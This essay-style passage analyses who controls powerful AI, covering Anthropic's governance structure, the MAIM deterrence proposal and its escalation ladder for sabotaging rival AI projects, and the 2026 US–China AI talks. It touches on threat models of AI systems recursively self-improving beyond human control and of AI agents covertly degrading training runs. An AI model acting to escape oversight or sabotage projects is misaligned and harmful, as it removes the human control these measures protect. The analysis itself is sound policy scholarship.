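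Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes two special shares. One belongs to a company owned by the seven co-founders and carries 50.1% of the vote on most matters put to shareholders. The other belongs to the Long-Term Benefit Trust and lets its trustees elect and remove a majority of Anthropic's directors. The trustees are supposed to have no financial interest in Anthropic.

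Neither Dario Amodei, the chief executive, nor his sister Daniela, the president and chair of the board, can use the founders' share alone. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, reports that unless a majority of founders agree, its votes split the same way as the ordinary shareholders' votes. With all seven founders in place, the Amodeis need the support of two others. The share disappears once there have been fewer than three founders for 90 days. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, reports that two charities have also irrevocably given Dario Amodei the right to vote their shares.

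The trust is the stronger check on paper. It picks four of the seven directors and can block company decisions, according to Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026). But the filing denies the trust any authority over daily management or strategy, as Popular AI's *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (2026) notes. If the trustees, who include former Federal Reserve chair Ben Bernanke, thought Amodei was abusing Anthropic's models, they would have to act through the directors, who can dismiss him.

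An empty seat can weaken that power considerably. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) found that, as of early October, the trust had filled only three of its four seats. The board therefore had three directors chosen by the trust and three by shareholders, and Amodei, the chief executive, could break a tie. Until the trust filled the fourth seat, its directors could not outvote the others to, for example, set new limits on his authority.

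Mowshowitz reads the filing as letting the founders and employees together overrule the trust. Giving employees a part in that decision could protect the public, since they are likely to know what the company is doing, but they might also side with their chief executive. After OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman on 17 November 2023, more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave. Altman was back within five days, and most of the directors who had dismissed him lost their seats. Rijo adds that Anthropic's employees lose their special voting shares if they join a competitor, so someone who resigned in protest and went to OpenAI would give up a vote.

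All these rules decide who runs Anthropic, not who can give instructions to its most capable internal models. The trust has a right to advance notice of some actions, including the transfer of a sufficiently capable model to someone else, according to loops. An executive who secretly used such a model inside the company would not be transferring it. Davidson and colleagues want security that is strong enough to stop senior executives from reaching a model without its safeguards. The directors could ask for proof of that. Anthropic's board has a safety and risk committee, which had two members in October, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*

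### Spreading access without spreading the danger

Every institution that receives a powerful model is another place from which someone could steal or misuse it. If 20 institutions each held a copy and each had a 2% chance of losing it in a given year, the chance of losing at least one that year would be 33%. The institutions could instead use the model over a network while its developer kept the only copy. The developer could then leave on safeguards that would not hinder a court's work, such as those that block help with biological weapons. But the developer could cut the court off, perhaps under pressure from the government the court was investigating. Contracts with two or three developers would reduce that risk without creating 20 copies to steal.

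Separate institutions can also fail together. *Compute-Sovereignty Capture* (2026) argues that dividing power over AI is useful only if no single coalition can disable every route to recovery. Suppose a country has three ways to reverse an illegal seizure of power: the legislature can instruct the army, the courts can instruct the police, and the opposition can publish evidence and call people onto the streets. If all three depend on one cloud provider, whoever controls that provider can block them all, and officials would keep their legal powers but be unable to use them. If each depends on a different provider, the plotters would have to control all three providers.

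A shared political party can link the branches as effectively as a shared cloud provider. Daryl Levinson and Richard Pildes argued in *Separation of Parties, Not Powers* (2006) that Congress checks a president much less when the same party controls both. In that case, giving AI to the legislature would mostly give it to the president's allies, so there is good reason to give the opposition its own access. Germany already does something similar with parliamentary inquiries, which a quarter of the Bundestag's members can force against the wishes of the majority.

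The most serious difficulty is that people have to be willing to use these powers. In 2024, eighteen members of South Korean President Yoon Suk Yeol's own party voted to end martial law. Three days later, most of the party walked out of a vote to impeach him, which failed. A second attempt succeeded the following week. With better AI, those lawmakers might have learned more about what Yoon had done, but they already knew enough to act, and many hesitated because of what impeachment would mean for their party.

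Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues would treat AI as a centre of power alongside people, the state and companies, with checks among all four. They acknowledge that their design assumes a government structure that can distribute power. A leader might gradually dismantle that structure without ever giving an order that a law-following AI system would refuse. For example, China removed its presidential term limit by a lawful vote, and AI systems that followed Chinese law would have carried out the result. Rules that divide control of AI are most likely to survive such a leader if legislatures pass them while governments still depend on human soldiers and officials, who can refuse to help anyone remove the rules.

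## Deterrence by sabotage, and the US–China talks of 2026

Giving AI to courts and legislatures may restrain a country's own government, but it does little to restrain a foreign one. The United States and China answer to no higher authority, so each has to rely on what it could do to the other. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that each country can keep the other from dominating it by threatening to sabotage the other's AI projects, which they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit. Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang ran Scale AI, which supplies training data, when the paper came out.

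### The threat and the steps of escalation

MAIM responds to two dangers. A rival that built superintelligence could gain a decisive strategic advantage if it kept control, or endanger every country, including its own allies, if it lost control. A state would have reason to stop the project in either case, so it would not need to work out which is more likely.

Hendrycks and colleagues expect both dangers to come mainly from an "intelligence recursion", their term for AI recursively improving itself with no people involved. They imagine 10,000 copies of an AI researcher, each working at 100 times human speed. Even if this made overall progress only ten times faster, it would fit a decade of development into a year. They think a country that tried such a recursion at full speed would probably lose control.

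A state that wanted to stop a rival's project could escalate in steps:

1. It spies on the project.
2. It secretly degrades the project, in ways that look like ordinary faults.
3. It openly attacks data centres or their power supply with cyberweapons.
4. It attacks them physically.
5. It widens the conflict, or threatens things that have nothing to do with AI.

Hendrycks and colleagues think physical attacks would probably be unnecessary. To keep the threat of sabotage from causing a war, they recommend that each government make clear which steps it is ready to take and why, so that neither side mistakes a limited cyberattack for the start of a wider one. They also recommend that governments put large data centres far from cities, keep smugglers from supplying chips to terrorists and reckless regimes, and let rivals confirm that an ordinary commercial data centre is not hiding a dangerous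 project.

The paper also advises governments not to make their AI projects immune to attack. In 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union similarly signed a treaty restricting missile defences, because a country that felt safe from retaliation might have been readier to attack. This advice is hard to reconcile with the paper's call to guard AI models against theft. A project would have to be secure enough to keep out a terrorist group but weak enough for a foreign intelligence agency to break into. This may be possible, because governments can bomb a power station and most thieves cannot. But if better digital security blocked the quiet forms of sabotage, only the violent ones would be left.

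Hendrycks and colleagues say that MAIM already describes the situation between the leading powers, without any treaty. They are persuasive about what states could do. The largest data centres stand above ground, and nobody can yet defend them against hypersonic missiles. Building one underground could take three to five times as long and bring the total cost to several hundred billion dollars.

Deterrence depends on people expecting such an attack, and it is less clear that anyone does. Investors bought shares in Anthropic in 2026 despite its huge commitments to buy computing power. They may have reasoned that a rival would attack only a bid for dominance, or they may not have considered the possibility of an attack.

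The paper's own historical examples also show restraint. In the early Cold War the philosopher Bertrand Russell proposed a preventive nuclear attack on the Soviet Union, and in the early 1960s American officials considered crippling China's nuclear programme. The United States did neither, and China tested its first bomb in 1964.

### How it differs from nuclear deterrence

Hendrycks and colleagues named MAIM after mutual assured destruction, or MAD, in which neither side dares to launch a nuclear attack because the other could still destroy it in return.

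| | Nuclear deterrence | MAIM |
|---|---|---|
| What a state threatens | To destroy the attacker's country | To disable the rival's AI project |
| When it would act | After an attack | Before the project succeeds |
| What it has to see | A nuclear attack | Research progress inside a rival's data centres |
| Whether the target could survive | Barely, as a functioning society | Yes, and it could rebuild |
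| Whether a state can safely wait | Yes, if enough of its weapons would survive a first strike | Only until the rival's AI could block sabotage |

Nuclear deterrence is stable mainly because leaders can wait before retaliating. A president who receives an uncertain warning of attack can hold fire, because missile submarines would survive and could still strike back. But a government that waits to sabotage an AI project may lose the chance for good.

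A threat that the target could survive is easier to believe but less frightening. A state that threatens to set a project back by a year has less to fear from carrying out its threat than a state that threatens to start a nuclear war.

In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) reply that critics should not judge MAIM by the standards of MAD. They say MAD itself has worked even when its assumptions were under strain. MAIM relies on acting first, so a state needs neither weapons that survive an attack nor proof of who attacked it. They compare MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme.

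The comparison with Iran is discouraging. Around 2010 the Stuxnet computer worm destroyed roughly a thousand of Iran's centrifuges, but Iran replaced them and later enriched more uranium than before. The United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, and in February 2026 it and Israel went to war with Iran. Sabotage delayed the programme but did not settle the dispute, even though Iran had no nuclear weapons with which to retaliate, whereas China has hundreds.

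### Seeing what a rival is doing

In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), the political scientist Jason Ross Arnold argues that neither the United States nor China could watch the other's research well enough for MAIM to work. He gives four reasons. Chips and data centres are visible but may not reveal a better algorithm; DeepSeek's R1, for example, surprised American officials. A breakthrough could come faster than spies can report it. Research is spread across many companies and sites. And a spy who learns how far a rival has got can also steal its methods, so the rival may treat spying as an attack.

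Arnold worries that a government could miss a real bid for dominance or mistake a harmless project for one. For example, if China stockpiled chips for a national cloud service, the United States might conclude that China was about to build superintelligence.

Even a good spy agency could raise mostly false alarms. Suppose one large AI project in 50 is a real bid for dominance, and the agency recognises 90% of the real ones but also wrongly flags 5% of the others. Out of 1,000 projects, it would raise 18 correct alarms and 49 false ones, so only 27% of its alarms would be correct.

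The government might attack anyway. Suppose it rates the harm of being dominated at 100 and the harm it would suffer from carrying out sabotage, mainly through the risk of war, at 10. If sabotage always works, attacking is worthwhile whenever the chance of a real threat is above 10%. A government that followed this rule would be acting sensibly on what it knew, yet nearly three quarters of its attacks would hit harmless projects.

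An inspection could prevent most of these mistakes if there were time for one. Let *q* be the chance that a rival making a real bid would finish before the inspectors reported. Waiting for them then has an expected cost of

0.27 × [100*q* + 10(1 − *q*)],

which is below 10 as long as *q* is less than about 30%. So the government should wait if the rival's research moves slowly and attack at once if it moves fast.

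The dispute between MAIM's supporters and its critics therefore depends partly on how fast a recursion would go. David Abecassis, one of the critics, argues that it could take days or weeks, too little time for rivals to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that in most projections it takes months to years. The acceleration METR measured at Anthropic fits the slower view so far, but people were still doing much of the work there.

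The evidence from 2026 on visibility is also mixed. Outsiders who looked only at released models could not tell that Anthropic's research had sped up, which supports Arnold's view. But if research compute matters as much as Tadepalli calculates, a country could hardly run a recursion without a large and visible supply of chips.

Another danger is that any one rival can decide to attack. If five countries were watching a harmless project and each had an independent 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm would be about 23%. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that poor visibility could lead to mistaken attacks, but say this is a problem with racing to build superintelligence, regardless of one's view of MAIM. They add that a country with a weak AI programme, such as Russia, might choose outright war if it lost hope of sabotaging the leaders or stealing their models.

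### Whether the threat would deter anyone

RAND Corporation researchers Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr doubt that the threat of sabotage would stop a determined state. Such a state loses its AI programme whether a rival sabotages it or it gives in and stops, so it may as well carry on.

In the earlier example of two equal AI holders, each needed a 50% chance of stopping the other, but a violator that failed lost everything, including its own half of the future. A country whose data centre has been sabotaged still has its army, its economy and its nuclear weapons. Let *s* be the chance that sabotage works and *f* the fraction of its own share that a country loses when it tries and fails. It holds back only if

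*f* ≥ (1 − *s*)/*s*.

At *s* = 0.5, deterrence requires that the country stand to lose its whole share, as in the earlier example. At 0.75 the required loss is a third of its share, and at 0.9 it is about 11%. If the country loses nothing from a failed attempt, only the certainty of sabotage can deter it.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM would be useful even against a country that kept racing anyway. Rivals could apply pressure step by step and reserve the harshest responses for the most dangerous methods, which would push the country towards safer ones. The country would also have to divert money from research to protection. If it still refused to negotiate or allow inspections, everyone would know what it intended.

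The first two effects raise *f*, so they answer part of the RAND objection. The inference about intentions is weaker. A country that fears sabotage has good reason to protect its data centres even if it has no plan to dominate anyone, so rivals could mistake self-defence for aggression. Secret sabotage is also a poor warning, because if engineers blame a failed training run on a software bug, their government learns nothing about how far its rival is prepared to go.

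The RAND authors also object that threatening sabotage is "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja say that this description better fits the pursuit of total dominance, and that sabotaging such a project would be self-defence. A government that believed it was defending itself would probably act whatever lawyers said, but other countries would struggle to judge its claim if the evidence came from spies.

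Critics also complain that MAIM has no clear red lines. Hendrycks and Khoja propose drawing one at a large fleet of AI systems designing their successors without human help. They also argue that deterrence can work without exact limits. For example, American generals have suggested that the United States might answer a devastating cyberattack with nuclear weapons. They haven't said how devastating it would have to be, yet nobody has taken down the American power grid.

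A vague threat may prevent a devastating attack but allow much of the preparation for one. In February 2024 American agencies said that Chinese state hackers had gained access to the networks of energy, water and transport companies, apparently so they could disrupt them in a future conflict. A country could also approach full automation of research gradually. OpenAI's agents already complete nearly half of some research tasks unaided. If that share rose by a few points a month, no single month would seem like the time to attack, and a rival would face the same choice as a dictator's colleagues watching him gather power.

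In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Oscar Delaney question whether either country could gain a decisive advantage when the two are only months apart. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum share this doubt in their paper against racing to AGI. They think a race would increase the risk of nuclear conflict and leave too little time for safety research, and they prefer cooperation, perhaps supported by carefully designed deterrence. Hendrycks and Khoja also see deterrence as a route to cooperation, since governments are unlikely to accept inspections unless they fear the alternative. The disagreement is mostly about whether threats would lead rivals to negotiate or frighten them into moving faster.

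### Reassurance and resilience as alternatives

A leading country could try to reassure its rivals instead of threatening them. Patell and Guest study how the United States might convince others that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. A small reassurance may be enough if a rival already has doubts. Suppose China's leaders think there is a 60% chance that a decisive advantage is possible, a 60% chance that the United States would get it first if so, and a 40% chance that it would then use it to threaten China's survival. The chance of all three is about 14%, which is high enough to justify an attack under the assumptions of the earlier example. If American assurances halved the last figure, the overall chance would fall to about 7% and China would do better to wait.

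Patell and Guest divide the possible assurances into two kinds. The first are costly signals, which a country with aggressive plans would be less willing to send. For example, a president could promise publicly to respect other countries' sovereignty, and would face a penalty for breaking that promise. They admit the penalty might be small, because American voters may not punish a leader for breaking a promise to an adversary if doing so benefits the United States. The second kind, which they call foreclosure guarantees, would make it very difficult or impossible for the United States to threaten other countries' survival even if it wanted to.

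The proposed reassurance measures include instructing AI models to respect other countries' sovereignty, controlling who in government may use the most powerful systems, and changing the rules on war powers. Reassurance would also have to cover private companies. When Google DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the best human players at the board game Go, Chinese military researchers treated its abilities as part of American state power.

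Two other RAND proposals aim to make waiting safer. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* recommends mutual restraint, assurance and resilience instead of threats of preventive war. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes that the United States make its AI industry more resilient, drawing on the developments that stabilised the Cold War.

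Resilience conflicts with MAIM, which depends on AI projects staying vulnerable. A resilient country can risk doubting an alarm because it could withstand an attack, as a country with missile submarines can. But nobody can stop a project that is immune to sabotage, and resilience does nothing about a rival that loses control of its AI. Which approach is better depends largely on whether a few months' lead would be decisive. If it would not, governments can safely rely on resilience and be patient.

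### What the two governments agreed in 2026

Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met three times between May and November 2026 and expected to meet again in Miami in December. They discussed AI guardrails in Beijing in May but signed nothing about them. Trump described them as "standard guardrails that we talk about all the time" (The Next Web, *Trump leaves Beijing saying he and Xi talked AI guardrails*).

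The two governments went further at the September summit in Washington, where they set up a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" to discuss risks and benefits and agreed to create a channel for communicating about AI incidents, according to the White House statement quoted in *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (The Korea Times, 2026). Trump prefers "super intelligence" to "artificial intelligence" because he thinks "artificial" makes the technology sound fake. Both governments confirmed the channel and said they would speed up work on military crisis communications (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026). But it was unclear which incidents would count or what each side would have to tell the other (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). The American trade representative, Jamieson Greer, said the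 meeting had brought "no specific new AI developments" (Mills, *Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement*, 2026).

Some people compared the channel to the hotline that the United States and the Soviet Union set up in 1963, after messages had taken hours to arrive during the Cuban missile crisis. The hotline limited no weapons, though within weeks the two countries signed a treaty restricting nuclear tests. A channel also helps only if the other side answers, and in February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from the American defence secretary.

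In Shenzhen on 19 November, Trump said that he and Xi favoured at least minimum guardrails but had not discussed what "minimum" meant (BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026)). Their public positions remained far apart. Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi wanted AI to stay under human control (Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026)).

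The next day the American Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the two presidents had also agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him as saying that AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions". This pledge covers more than the November 2024 agreement between Joe Biden and Xi that people should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. But Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government has explained how the new pledge will work.

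"Involved" could mean very little. If an AI system proposed 1,000 targets in a day, a single officer approving them all would have less than a minute and a half for each, even without sleeping. The word "major" also leaves room for the first steps of MAIM, since an AI agent secretly degrading a rival's training run would probably not count as a major military action.

Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened its limits on China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies can rent in overseas data centres. Bessent said the best chip China could buy, with a licence, was still Nvidia's second-tier H200, and that China had ordered few while it tried to build its own. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) describes friendly talks that left the chip dispute unresolved.

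| Measure | Whom it binds | How anyone could check it |
|---|---|---|
| Incident channel and dialogue | Nobody legally; both governments agreed to them | By seeing whether the other side reports incidents and answers |
| Minimum guardrails | Nobody, because nobody has defined them | There is nothing yet to check |
| People in military decisions | Nobody legally | No method announced |
| American chip limits | Sellers and users of chips that fall under American law | Licences and inspections, run by the United States |

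The only binding measure is therefore one the United States imposed unilaterally, and it restrains China's AI development, not US development. None of the shared promises includes a way to verify compliance.

The year's events only partly fit MAIM. An incident channel is the sort of measure Hendrycks and colleagues recommend, because it lowers the risk that one government will misread the other. But neither government publicly set out steps of escalation or named a red line, and an unclear threat is unlikely to deter much. The two governments may have set out these steps or red lines privately. Secret sabotage could also have gone unnoticed, since it is designed to look like an ordinary fault.

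The paper also predicts that a superpower will not accept a large disadvantage in AI. American policy in 2026 tested this prediction. Bessent said American companies had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. China's visible responses were to build its own chips and ask for cooperation on safety, and Anthropic says Chinese developers were also copying its models. This is how a country responds when it thinks it can still catch up. If China came to think it couldn't, tighter chip limits would give it more reason to consider sabotage.

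The governments may not want the same kind of stability. In nuclear strategy, "strategic stability" usually means that neither side gains by striking first. Both governments used the phrase after the Beijing summit, but Liu (2026), in *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing*, finds that they meant different things by it, with Washington presenting a package of deals and Beijing a doctrine.

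In Shenzhen, Trump also told Xi that they would never have a problem as long as the two of them were in charge, so their understanding may not last once they leave office.

### Why a foreign rival would not protect citizens

Even if MAIM worked perfectly and neither country could ever dominate the other, each government could still use AI to rule its own people without their consent. Hendrycks and colleagues give two reasons for sabotage: a bid for dominance over other states and a loss of control. A government that used obedient AI to watch its citizens and replace its police would give its rival neither reason. Hendrycks and colleagues do warn that a country with a monopoly on superintelligence could become an "unshakable totalitarian regime". MAIM would make it less likely that one such regime ruled the world, but it would not stop both governments from becoming such regimes within their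 own territory.

As in the three-actor example, a foreign rival has reason to help a government's victims only if it fears being next, and a nuclear-armed rival has little to fear from a government that mistreats its own people. Helping them could also start a war. When Soviet troops crushed the Hungarian uprising in 1956, the United States condemned the invasion but did not intervene. After the Tiananmen killings in 1989, President George H. W. Bush suspended arms sales to China, but within a month he secretly sent his national security adviser to Beijing to preserve the relationship.

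Two secure governments might go further and tacitly agree to leave each other's citizens alone. Suppose each could gain 2 a year by helping the other's opposition, for instance with tools to evade surveillance, and would lose 5 a year if the other did the same to it. If both interfere, each ends up losing 3. A government that breaks the truce gains 2 this year and then loses 3 every year after. Let δ be the weight it puts on next year compared with this one. It keeps the truce if

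3δ/(1 − δ) ≥ 2, or δ ≥ 0.4.

Almost any government that expects to stay in power is that patient. The truce is structured like a price-fixing cartel, with citizens in the place of customers, and the governments would not need to discuss it. The White House said in September that the new relationship would rest on "respect, fairness, and reciprocity". In Chinese diplomacy, mutual respect generally includes respect for each other's political system.

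Rivalry has sometimes helped citizens. In 1952 the American Justice Department urged the Supreme Court to end school segregation, partly because racial discrimination supplied "grist for the Communist propaganda mills". In 1975 Western governments got the Soviet Union to sign the Helsinki Accords, which included a statement on human rights, and Soviet dissidents formed groups to monitor whether their government complied.

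In both cases the rivals were competing for the good opinion of other countries and of their own public. A foreign government can embarrass a ruler, but this helps only if people at home are strong enough to use it. American judges could order schools to desegregate, but the Soviet authorities had jailed or exiled most of the Moscow monitoring group by 1982.

Fear of foreign enemies has also led governments to give their people more rights, because they needed soldiers and workers. In 1918, after years of total war, Britain gave the vote to nearly all adult men and to many women. A state that relied on automated weapons and factories could defend itself without making such concessions. AI could therefore make a country safer from foreign attack while removing one of the main reasons its government had to listen to its people.

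The promises governments are now discussing would not fill that gap. The Shenzhen pledge on human involvement covers armies but not police or domestic surveillance. A model that followed instructions to respect foreign sovereignty might refuse to help invade a country but might also refuse to help that country's dissidents.

Some limits on how a leader can use AI could serve both foreign rivals and citizens. A president who needed the legislature's consent to use the most powerful AI abroad would find it easier to reassure other governments, and could find it harder to use that AI at home. A foreign rival might have some interest in another country keeping its checks and balances, because a ruler with no limits at home is harder to trust. But the rival has no good way to defend them. If AI did most of a country's work, sabotaging its data centres would also shut down services that citizens,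 courts and the opposition relied on, and could give the ruler an emergency to justify tighter control.
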